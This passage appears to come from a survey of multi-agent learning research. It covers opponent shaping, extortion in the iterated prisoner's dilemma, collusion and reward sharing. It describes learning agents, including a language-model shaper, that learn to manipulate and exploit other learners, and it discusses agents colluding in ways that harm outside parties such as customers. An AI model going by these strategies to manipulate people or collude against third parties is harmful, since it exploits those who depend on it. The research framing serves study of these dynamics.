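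The Coin Game results made Khan and colleagues doubt that the game was a good test. The Good Shepherd earned the most there despite having no memory, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just taken whose coin. A skilled shaper could also stop a new learner from learning at all by reaching every coin first. They reduced this problem by showing each agent the grid from its own position. A better shaper also does not necessarily lead to a higher combined score. SHAPER and its opponent together earned 1.28 per episode, while M-FOS and its opponent earned 5.40.

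IPD in the Matrix is a game with about 30 times as many states as earlier shaping tests. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on a grid that they can only partly see. When one agent hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. SHAPER raised both agents' rewards to about four times what two naive learners earned. It did this partly by taking most of the "defect" coins early in the trial, which left its opponent mainly "cooperate" coins. In a matrix game, a shaper can't steer learning by limiting the opponent's options in this way. The training method also mattered, since M-FOS earned only 7.42 when trained with PPO.

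Khan and colleagues also had shapers trained on naive learners play one another in this game. The agents did not update their parameters during play, but SHAPER and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. Two SHAPER agents earned 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents earned 16.3 each, but when SHAPER played M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1 respectively. Two copies of The Good Shepherd earned nothing. Skill at shaping naive learners is therefore a poor predictor of how well two shapers will score against each other.

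### How much experience shaping needs

Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, asked how much experience a shaper needs to learn a nearly optimal meta-policy. They built R-FOS, a version of M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table and rounds policies to points on a grid. It learns with R-MAX, an algorithm that treats each option as the best possible until it has tried that option a set number of times. Its opponents are naive Q-learners.

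Let |S| be the number of situations in the original game, |A| the number of actions, n the number of agents and λ the grid spacing. If the shaper observes policies, the number of meta-game states is at most

(2√(n|S||A|)/λ + 1) raised to the power n|S||A|.

Even one-shot matching pennies, with one situation, two actions and two agents, allows about 2.8 million states at a spacing of 0.1. The shaper can choose among roughly 860 policies in each state, so the table could need 2.4 billion entries. Fung and colleagues found this version too large to run.

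If the shaper instead observes the last h rounds of play, their bound on the experience it needs grows in proportion to

(|S||A|)²ⁿʰ.

In matching pennies this is 16ʰ, so each extra round of memory multiplies the bound by 16. Fung and colleagues' experiments with two, three and four rounds of memory roughly matched this, but only after they had reduced the shaper's choice to heads or tails.

These are upper bounds for a learner that must try every entry in a table separately. A neural network can generalise from one opponent policy to similar ones, so M-FOS may need far less experience. According to the analysis, shaping is hard because the number of possible opponent policies or histories grows exponentially with the size of the game, the number of agents and the length of memory. The analysis covers only the shaping of naive learners and leaves the case of two agents that shape each other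 to later work.

### Shaping a language model as it trains

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts SHAPER to language models. Because these models have no recurrent memory that survives from one episode to the next, the adapted method, ShapeLLM, writes the memory into the prompt. Before each round, the shaper reads the rules, the last joint action (which provides history), and a count of how often each joint action has occurred in the trial (which provides context).

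Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and each chose its action by producing a single letter. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The naive learner saw only the rules and the last joint action. Both players were updated with PPO, the naive learner after every episode and the shaper after every trial. The IPD payoffs were the ones used here, except that a lone defector got 4 instead of 5.

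After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round, with the shaper's reward first. The averages are over five runs for pairs with a shaper and five or ten for pairs without one.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
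| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the IPD, the shaper earned almost the maximum of 4 by defecting against an opponent that kept cooperating. Neither tit-for-tat nor extortion could achieve this, since the opponent would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and finally reduced it further. Opponents that were less cooperative at the start took longer to exploit, but the shaper still ended with at least 3.95. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, its reward fell to 3.50.

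The cooperative results depend more on the incentives. In Stag Hunt, nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, while every run with a shaper ended with both players hunting stag. Both players prefer that outcome, so the shaper only had to solve a coordination problem. In the last game, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, which made mutual cooperation its best outcome. The learner kept its ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not work, because the shaper then cooperated while the learner defected.

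A control experiment tested whether the extra information alone explained the results by giving one of two naive learners a count of the joint actions in the current episode. The IPD still ended in mutual defection. But the control gave both players the same learning rate, while the shaper's rate in the IPD and Chicken had been a tenth of the naive learner's. Some of the shaper's advantage may therefore come from changing more slowly than its opponent.

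ShapeLLM also provides a different kind of evidence from SHAPER. The procedure initialises the players at the start of training, with no stated reset between trials, and the final games pair each shaper with the opponent it trained with. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can steer one particular learner through its training, but not that the resulting shaper could steer a new one.

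### The cost of repeated training runs

Learning the opponent's responses from experience removes the need for derivatives but requires many complete training runs. In the matrix games in The Good Shepherd, the differentiable version used 10,000 outer steps, each with one training run of 50 updates, or 500,000 opponent updates in all. The version without derivatives did 256 training runs at each outer step, or 2.56 million runs and 128 million opponent updates in all.

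This is practical when the opponent is a table of five probabilities. M-FOS processed 4,096 trials at a time in the matrix games, where a formula gives the value of each pair of policies. If a single training run took an hour, 2.56 million runs would take about 290 years of computing time. In the Coin Game, each M-FOS trial had only 16 episodes of 16 steps, and each ShapeLLM trial included only five opponent updates.

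The shaper also needs an opponent that it can restart. A designer can reset a simulated learner as often as necessary, but not a person or another company's system. So in practice the shaper has to train on simulated opponents, and what it learns is useful only to the extent that the real opponent learns as they do.

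## How extortion can lead to cooperation or to exploitation

Several shapers in the previous section learned to extort their opponents, keeping most of the gains from cooperation. But pairs of shapers that trained together often cooperated on equal terms. A discovery about the IPD, made five years before LOLA, helps explain both results.

### An extortion strategy in the IPD

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. Call the extorter X and its target Y, and let their average scores be s_X and s_Y. Since mutual defection pays 1 each, a player's surplus is its average score minus 1. An extortion strategy with factor χ enforces

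s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

With χ = 3, X's surplus is always three times Y's. The table gives one strategy that does this.

| Previous round | X's probability of cooperating | X's surplus minus three times Y's |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, X must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so the average change in its cooperation from one round to the next is zero. After mutual cooperation, the expected change is 11/13 − 1, or −4/26. After the other three outcomes, it is −13/26, 7/26 and 0. These changes are the numbers in the last column divided by 26, so that column must also average zero, which is the relation above. Y's behaviour affects only how often each outcome occurs.

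Y can therefore choose how large the scores are, but not how the players divide the surplus:

| Y's behaviour | X's average score | Y's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner that adapts to raise its own score gives in to extortion because it always receives a quarter of the joint surplus. Mutual defection pays the pair 2 in total, while every other outcome pays 5 or 6, and the total is highest when Y always cooperates. Retaliating would only lower Y's own score. Press and Dyson simulated a target that took small steps up the gradient of its own score against an extorter with a factor of 5. They ran ten versions that differed in how easily the target could change each of its probabilities, and all ten ended at the extorter's maximum, with 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. They did not prove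 that this always happens. The target also needs some reason to cooperate, and its best score falls towards 1 as χ grows.

### Two extorters that learn

Extortion looks like a poor basis for cooperation between equals. If both players hold to extortion strategies, each must have a larger surplus than the other, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* makes this point about fixed strategies (2012). But shapers can change their strategies. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how cooperation can follow:

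1. A shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them.
2. Two extorting shapers that train against each other push each other towards cooperation.
3. A population that includes both naive learners and shapers supplies both pressures at once.

They first tested this account with memory-one strategies and exact gradients, using payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. The shaper differentiated through the naive learner's whole training, so it had white-box access.

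In the first test, shapers learned to extort naive learners even when they started out defecting. A naive learner learns to defect against a shaper that always defects, and to cooperate with one that sometimes rewards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues fitted Press and Dyson's formula to 64 of the learned policies and found a good match, which they did not find for random policies.

They then took shapers that had learned extortion and trained them against each other, with each following the ordinary gradient of its own reward. Both became cooperative because of the quarter share. As long as X is an extorter, Y earns more by cooperating more, and vice versa. Gradient steps are small, so each stays an extorter long enough to give the other this incentive.

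In the third test, shapers faced both naive learners and other shapers. Shapers in this mixed group learned to cooperate with one another, while a group of only shapers remained stuck in mutual defection. Even agents that started with a 1 per cent chance of cooperating learned to cooperate in the mixed group, because the presence of naive learners gave them a reason to start rewarding cooperation. Tit-for-tat was not stable there either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that taught naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

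The same account explains when LOLA cooperates. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the actual opponent's parameters. With few look-ahead steps, the simulated learner stays close to the opponent, so the LOLA agent faces something like another extorter. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moves far away, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps earned little. One of their policies extorted a new naive learner, so the agents had not simply learned to defect. Mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the opponent as it currently is, raised the agents' rewards.

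### COALA-PG

Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) for games where exact gradients are unavailable. As in SHAPER, the shaper is a single recurrent network that retains information from earlier episodes of the trial, but it is trained by policy gradient instead of evolution strategies.

The main difficulty is that a naive learner usually updates from a batch of B games played in parallel. COALA-PG multiplies the score of each action in game b by

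(1/B) [R_now(b) + Σ R_later(c)], summed over all B games c,

and adds up the results for all actions in all games. R_now(b) is the shaper's reward in the rest of the current episode of game b, and R_later(c) is its reward in all later episodes of game c. An action affects only its own game until the episode ends. The opponent then updates from the whole batch, so the action affects later play in every game.

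Suppose a batch has B = 16 games and one defection gains the shaper 1 now, but the opponent's resulting update lowers the shaper's total reward from later episodes by 0.2 in each game. The total effect is 1 − 16 × 0.2 = −2.2, so COALA-PG discourages the defection. The M-FOS rule, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from published code, averages later rewards over the batch but does not divide the current reward by B. It would value the defection at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and encourage it. The same error occurs with ordinary policy gradients if they credit an action only with later rewards in its own game.

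COALA-PG needs no higher derivatives because, as in M-FOS, the opponent's update is part of the environment. The standard policy gradient theorem then gives the gradient of the expected reward per trial, using only first derivatives of the shaper's log-probabilities. The formula leaves out the shaper's rewards from the other games during the current episode, but the action can't affect them, so their contribution averages to zero.

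The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as opponents learn by the same rule in every trial. Naive learners meet this condition, but other shapers that are still training do not. Meulemans and colleagues used an ordinary policy gradient for games between shapers.

In the sampled IPD experiments, each trial had 20 episodes of ten rounds, with 16 games in parallel and five runs per method. COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners defected little at first, then exploited the learners towards the end of the trial. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less. When three quarters of the opponents were naive learners and the rest were other shapers, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another while still extorting the naive learners. M-FOS agents ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents trained without naive learners in the pool. But when a COALA-PG agent trained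 with an M-FOS agent and naive learners, it led the M-FOS agent to cooperate, and both earned about 0.85 per round, where full mutual cooperation earns 1.

The agents had to infer from play what kind of opponent they faced, but the training procedure used a different gradient for each kind, so it required the naive opponents to be identified.

Meulemans and colleagues also went beyond matrix games by testing CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a five-by-four grid, in which a player can freeze the other for five steps. COALA-PG agents led naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the COALA-PG agents less often. In a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the other methods. Naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so in the mixed pool they began each trial as copies of the current shapers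 and were therefore already skilled players.

### Learners that adapt within an episode

COALA-PG still separates naive learners from shapers, which update less often. Weis and colleagues asked whether one agent could fill both roles. Through in-context learning, a sequence model can use the history of play to adapt to its opponent during an episode without changing its weights. Such an agent resembles a naive learner within an episode, while its weight updates let it learn to shape other agents that adapt in this way.

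The agents played a 100-round IPD with the payoffs used by Meulemans and colleagues. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy, whose five probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. The learning agent received no label identifying its opponent.

An agent that faces random opponents benefits from finding out how each one behaves. If an opponent's reply depends only on the agent's last move, then with these payoffs, cooperating gives the agent a higher payoff than defecting when the opponent is more than 0.5 more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Only one in eight randomly drawn opponents of this kind meets this condition. An agent that always cooperated would therefore do badly, but one that always defected would miss the higher payoff available from opponents that reward cooperation.

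Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and others with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely. Over ten runs, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

Two changes made this cooperation collapse into mutual defection:

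- **Identified opponents.** The agent received the fixed strategies' probabilities at the start of an episode, or a signal that its opponent was a learning agent. It no longer had to infer anything from play.
- **No mixed pool.** The agent trained only against another learning agent.

The second result is easier to interpret for A2C than for PPI. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training data, which had come from 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies, with random actions. That change may have contributed to the collapse.

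They also tested the steps separately. PPI agents trained only on fixed strategies learned to find the best response within an episode. New agents trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. Two of these extorters then learned to cooperate when trained together. This last step was less reliable for A2C agents, which first moved towards cooperation but fell back to defection in some runs. The A2C extorters had also learned an irregular strategy that may have exploited peculiarities of the frozen agent.

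With this method, the agent no longer needs a model of the opponent's learning rule, access to its parameters or a separate class of naive learners. But the designer still decides to use fixed strategies as opponents in half the episodes, and chooses those strategies. In the IPD, five random numbers produce a wide range of behaviour, including some reciprocity, but in Cleanup a network with random weights would mostly wander about, so the designer would need another way to produce opponents worth adapting to.

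Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models), because these already learn in context and train on diverse behaviour. Their experiments support the mechanism only in the IPD, with small recurrent networks. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could also adapt in context, yet they learned to defect in self-play. This is consistent with the result without a mixed pool, and it means that in-context learning alone is not enough for cooperation.

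### Who gains from one-sided shaping

A shaper that steers a less capable learner for its own benefit is manipulating it, though the target may still be better off. In the numerical example, the target earns 1.91 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the other methods, even though they did more of the cleaning.

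That reply is weaker when the shaper keeps changing its policy. With these payoffs, a fixed extortion strategy cannot keep the target's long-run average payoff below 1, because the joint surplus is never negative and the target receives a quarter of it. But M-FOS and the language-model shaper in the previous section kept changing how they played, and they pushed naive learners below what always defecting would have earned them. In the experiments, shaping sometimes benefited both players and sometimes left the target worse off.

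Another reply is that extortion turns into cooperation once everyone can shape. The experiments support this for agents that train together and learn on the same timescale. Meulemans and colleagues expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA, because a LOLA agent updates during the trial, like a naive learner, and never sees how the COALA-PG agent changes between trials. They therefore did not train the two against each other. Their untested prediction suggests that a shaper can become the target of another shaper that plans over a longer period. COALA-PG agents also kept extorting naive learners even after learning to cooperate with each other.

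The evidence comes from simulated learners. Whether an agent could steer people in the same way depends on how people learn, which these experiments did not test.

### Whether refusing to adapt protects the target

Extortion works on a target that adapts, so the target might do better by refusing to adapt. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players, and it helps the target only if the extorter notices and lowers its demand.

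Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles, so that the target keeps a fixed strategy and the extorter adjusts its factor to maximise its own score. They identify several classes of "unbending" strategies, against which a larger factor lowers the extorter's score. One such strategy cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 if only the extorter defected, 0.8 if only the target defected, and 0.2 after mutual defection. By the same reasoning as before, it enforces s_Y − 3 = 2(s_X − 3). Combining this with the extorter's own relation gives the scores in the right-hand column, with the extorter's score first.

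| Extorter's factor | Target always cooperates | Target holds to the unbending strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 1 (an equal split) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |

Against the unbending strategy, the extorter gains by lowering its factor to 1. If it keeps a factor of 3, the target earns 1.40, less than it would get by giving in. The player that can commit for longer has the advantage. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) reports that players that react only to the last move can also be led by unbending players towards full cooperation or a forgiving form of tit-for-tat.

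A fixed strategy protects an agent from exploitation only if it punishes exploitation. SHAPER exploited an opponent whose policy had become fixed. But when new agents learned to play against the fixed Advantage Alignment agents of Piche and colleagues, they found no better reply than cooperating.

In experiments that Chen and Fu summarise, people often refused extortion, which made it less profitable but did not reliably stop it. Computer players with fixed extortion strategies earned more than their human opponents, but they lost much of the possible gain because people cooperated much less with them. In other experiments, people who extorted received a bonus for being more competitive. Their opponents eventually gave up trying to discipline them, though occasional defections still reduced the extorters' payoffs.

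### Collusion against third parties

Cooperation between shapers can harm people outside the game. Press and Dyson note that researchers have used the IPD to model cartel pricing. Suppose two firms cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each firm's reward from 1 to 3, at the customers' expense. Neither firm's reward includes the customers' losses, so a shaper has the same incentive to cooperate whether cooperation helps or harms outsiders.

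This concern rests on argument, because none of the experiments in this section included a third party that could lose. A ban on shaping would not rule out collusion, since Bertrand and colleagues proved that simple Q-learners sharing one table can learn to cooperate without shaping.

Outsiders have some protection if their responses affect the agents' rewards. For example, a shaper among competing firms has a reason to consider customers' reactions if they can buy elsewhere, but not if they have no alternative. Someone who controls the agents' training could also try to prevent collusion by identifying opponents to the agents or removing the mixed pool, since either change led to defection in the experiments of Weis and colleagues. But those experiments made the changes from the start of training, not to agents that had already learned to cooperate, and the same measures would also prevent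 cooperation that benefits everyone.

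## Sharing a fixed proportion of reward

In the simplest form of reward sharing, two agents agree in advance that each will keep a proportion k of the reward it earns and give the rest to the other. The agents don't have to predict how each other learns, but they can't back out of the agreement once they receive their rewards.

### Equal exchange in the prisoner's dilemma

The exchange makes no difference when both agents earn the same reward, so mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. When one agent defects alone, the defector keeps 5k and the cooperator receives 5(1 − k).

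| Proportion kept | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5k, which means k ≤ 0.6. Against a defector, the condition is 5(1 − k) ≥ 1, which means k ≤ 0.8. Both conditions hold when k ≤ 0.6, which makes cooperation a dominant choice, meaning it is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. Below 0.6 it is strictly better.

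Between 0.6 and 0.8, an agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, as in Chicken. Exchanging too little reward therefore replaces mutual defection with a contest in which each agent tries to defect while the other cooperates.

The same threshold applies to a naive learner. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, the slope of an agent's reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −k(1 + q) + (1 − k)(4 − q). At k = 0.6 this equals 1 − q, which is positive but shrinks to zero as the other agent approaches full cooperation. At k = 0.5 the slope is always at least 0.5, so a designer who wants fast learning would share somewhat more than the minimum.

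### When only one agent shares

Now suppose that agent 1 gives away a fraction g of its reward and agent 2 gives nothing. While agent 1 defects, agent 2 earns 5g by cooperating and 1 + g by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate once g exceeds one quarter. With g just above one quarter, agent 1 earns about 3.75 and agent 2 about 1.25, and both do better than under mutual defection.

Agent 1 continues to defect because giving away a fixed fraction reduces all its own payoffs by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged. Sharing changes the recipient's incentives, so agent 1 would only have a reason to cooperate if agent 2 shared too. Agent 1 has little reason to ask for that, since it gets 3.75 now and would get 3 from mutual cooperation. The joint reward is 5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation, so sharing can benefit both agents and still fall short of the best joint outcome.

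The division also resembles extortion, since agent 1 gains 2.75 relative to mutual defection and agent 2 gains only 0.25. An agent that can commit first would therefore rather be the only one to share a quarter of its reward than enter an equal exchange. If both agents share a quarter, a lone defector and its partner still get 3.75 and 1.25, but the arrangement does not determine which of them will defect.

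### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) work out how much reward agents must give up before cooperation becomes dominant. They define a social dilemma more narrowly than Hughes and colleagues do. Each agent's cooperation must raise the group's total reward whatever the others do, each agent must sometimes gain by defecting, and all must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They consider a dilemma resolved when the actions that maximise the total reward are dominant for every agent.

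With n agents, equal exchange gives agent i

k rᵢ + (1 − k)/(n − 1) × (the sum of everyone else's rewards).

The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest k that resolves the dilemma. It always lies between 1/n and 1, because at k = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total and so does best by maximising it. The higher the level, the less sharing is needed. The level is 0.75 in Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 4 instead of the usual 5, and two thirds in their Chicken and Stag Hunt.

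Equal exchange can waste reward on agents whose behaviour doesn't matter to the giver. In the general case, a matrix T specifies the proportion tᵢⱼ of its reward that agent i gives to agent j, with tᵢᵢ as the part it keeps. The general self-interest level is the highest value that the smallest of these kept proportions can take while cooperation stays dominant. Because rewards after transfers are weighted sums of the original ones, a linear programme can find it. The programme maximises a number z under three conditions:

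1. Every agent keeps at least z of its reward.
2. Every agent's proportions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. For each combination of the others' actions, no agent earns more after transfers by defecting than by cooperating.

Two three-player games show that unequal sharing helps in some cases but not others. In both games, a defector gains 1, and a cooperator gives up that gain to create a benefit of 3 for others. In the first, the benefit is split equally between the other two players. Each player can keep at most 0.6 of its reward, and no unequal arrangement improves on this. In the second, player 1's cooperation benefits only player 2, player 2's benefits only player 3, and player 3's benefits only player 1. Equal sharing again lets each player keep 0.6, but everyone can keep 0.75 if each player gives the rest of its reward only to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

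The gap widens with more players. The formulas of Willis and colleagues give these values for ten players and the same costs and benefits:

| Who gains from a player's cooperation | Kept under equal exchange | Kept under the best matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One neighbour | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A central "tycoon", who in turn affects everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a fourth arrangement, players sit in a circle and affect near neighbours more than distant ones. As the circle grows, the largest proportion of reward that players can keep while still cooperating falls only to about 0.43, because the reward shared between neighbours is enough to induce cooperation. The difficulty of getting players to cooperate therefore depends on who affects whom as well as on the size of the group.

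The computation needed to find the matrix grows quickly with the number of players, n, because the third condition produces n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities. On a laptop, the programme took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen. Just writing down the payoffs of a 30-player game would take about 30 billion numbers.

The method also does little to ensure fairness. If one player's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma are three times the other's, the minimal transfer changes the rewards for mutual cooperation from 9 and 3 to 6 each. The richer player may object, although it still gets more than the 3 it would get under mutual defection. In Chicken, a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 4 from going straight and would refuse an agreement that gives 3. Even if the terms are acceptable, the agents need a common currency that they all value equally and a way to make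 the agreement binding.

### The selfishness level

An older measure, the selfishness level, runs in the opposite direction, so high values indicate a difficult game. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the group's total reward to each player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

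Apt and Schäfer calculate the level as the ratio of a player's gain from deviating from the best joint outcome to the group's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 while the total reward falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. Each player then weighs its own reward by 3 and the other's by 2, the same ratio as keeping 0.6 of its reward and giving away 0.4. With n players, a level of α corresponds to each player keeping (1 + α)/(1 + nα) of its reward.

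The two measures can still differ because being an equilibrium is a weaker requirement than being a dominant choice. In the version of Stag Hunt where two hare hunters get 1 each, mutual stag hunting is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who expects the other to hunt hare will do the same, and making stag hunting dominant requires the players to exchange one third of their rewards.

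Willis and colleagues give the example of a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal exchange can make all three of these outcomes equilibria, but because it treats the players alike, it doesn't determine which one should defect. An unequal exchange matrix can make one chosen outcome dominant, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

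Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, each player picks a share of a resource, and its value per unit falls as total use rises. When the group's total payoff is at its maximum, a small increase ε in one player's share raises that player's payoff roughly in proportion to ε but lowers the group's total only in proportion to ε². The ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so any player that favours itself even slightly will overuse the resource a little. Only complete pooling, where each keeps 1/n, removes the incentive. Partial sharing could still bring the players close to the optimum, since the result only concerns reaching it exactly.

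### Estimating the threshold with learning agents

Games such as Harvest and Cleanup have no payoff table to put into a linear programme. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the threshold for equal exchange by training agents instead. A Markov game is one that moves through a series of states depending on what the players do. Their procedure has three stages:

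1. Train PPO agents on their own rewards, starting with one player and adding others until the game is full. In a dilemma these agents usually end up selfish.
2. Continue training the same agents while lowering k in steps, down to the fully pooled reward at 1/n.
3. Take the largest k at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total found at any k.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding because the exchange has to change habits they have already learned. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, with five independent runs.

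| Proportion kept | Total reward in Commons Harvest | Total reward in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Both games had seven players. Willis and colleagues place the threshold between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The Commons Harvest estimate is based on an obvious jump. The Clean Up estimate is less secure, because the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06 and they used a significance cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher.

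At k = 0.29, an agent gives away about 70 per cent of its reward, but this is divided among six others. Its own apple therefore still counts about two and a half times as much to it as an apple eaten by any one of them. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding ratio at the threshold is only one and a half.

The thresholds also describe what these learners can achieve, which may be well short of the best possible play. In Commons Harvest, one agent playing alone collected more than a group of seven sharing agents did together. Agents that started with single-player skills and had not first become selfish in a group learned more slowly, but they learned to cooperate at values of k slightly above the threshold. This suggests that escaping a bad equilibrium takes more sharing than avoiding one.

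In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help. Red mushrooms reward only the player who eats them, while green ones give twice as much reward, split among all five players. Eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow, so even a selfish player does best to eat green ones and benefit when others eat the new growth. The game is therefore not a dilemma, though it looks like one. PPO learned to eat green mushrooms only when the number of players increased gradually. So a poor collective result can come from weak learning, which changing the incentives won't fix.

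### Agents built to value others' rewards

A designer can get similar incentives without any payment, by writing concern for others into an agent's objective. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, set out three common forms. In a single round with two agents earning r₁ and r₂, they reduce to the following:

| Preference | What agent 1 maximises | Effect in the prisoner's dilemma |
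|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | r₁ + w r₂ | Cooperation is dominant if w is at least 2/3 |
| Social value orientation | r₁ cos φ + r₂ sin φ | Cooperation is dominant if the angle φ is at least about 34° |
| Inequity aversion | r₁, minus a times any shortfall and b times any lead | Cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator if b is at least 0.4, but never to a defector |

The first two put fixed weights on the two rewards, so their thresholds are the same 3 to 2 ratio as before. Inequity aversion depends on the difference between the rewards. A lone defector leads by 5, and a large enough penalty on that lead makes exploitation unattractive. But a player who cooperates with a defector falls 5 behind, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium and the game becomes a kind of Stag Hunt. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern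 for others' welfare with concern for fairness and takes future rewards into account.

Whether such agents are still self-interested depends on which reward one counts. They maximise their own objective, but any learner does that by construction. In terms of the game's own payoffs, a prosocial agent facing a selfish one cooperates and gets 0, when it could have got 1 by defecting. Two designers who care only about the game's payoffs therefore face the original prisoner's dilemma when they choose whether to build prosocial agents.

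A binding exchange avoids this because each side can make its sharing conditional on the other's, and both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. Willis and colleagues raise a similar objection to built-in preferences, arguing that independent agents may have no reason to adopt them and that the extra reward has no source. The objection is weaker when one designer controls every agent, since that designer can choose preferences that serve the group.

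The difference shows in how much the agents that do the cooperative work earn. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Clean Up. Prosocial agents that could see one another's rewards produced the most apples, 1,530, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In the seven-player version with reward exchange, Willis and colleagues also saw one agent become a full-time cleaner that ate no apples, but it still received part of the reward for the apples the others ate. At k = 0.25, such a cleaner would receive an eighth of the group's total reward, or seven eighths of the average agent's share.

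Reward sharing usually requires agents to see everyone's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it saw others do. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 assumes that an apple is worth 1 to its neighbour too. Each agent still needed the others' observations and actions during training.

Replacing the true rewards with agents' own reward models worked well in two of three games. In Escape Room, some agents must lose 1 point of reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave and gain 10 each. Selfish learners never pulled it, while the best agents using their own reward models reached the optimum. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with reward models produced about 12 per cent less than the most productive group, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of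 the apples. In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents with the true rewards produced more, but one agent received nearly all the extra.

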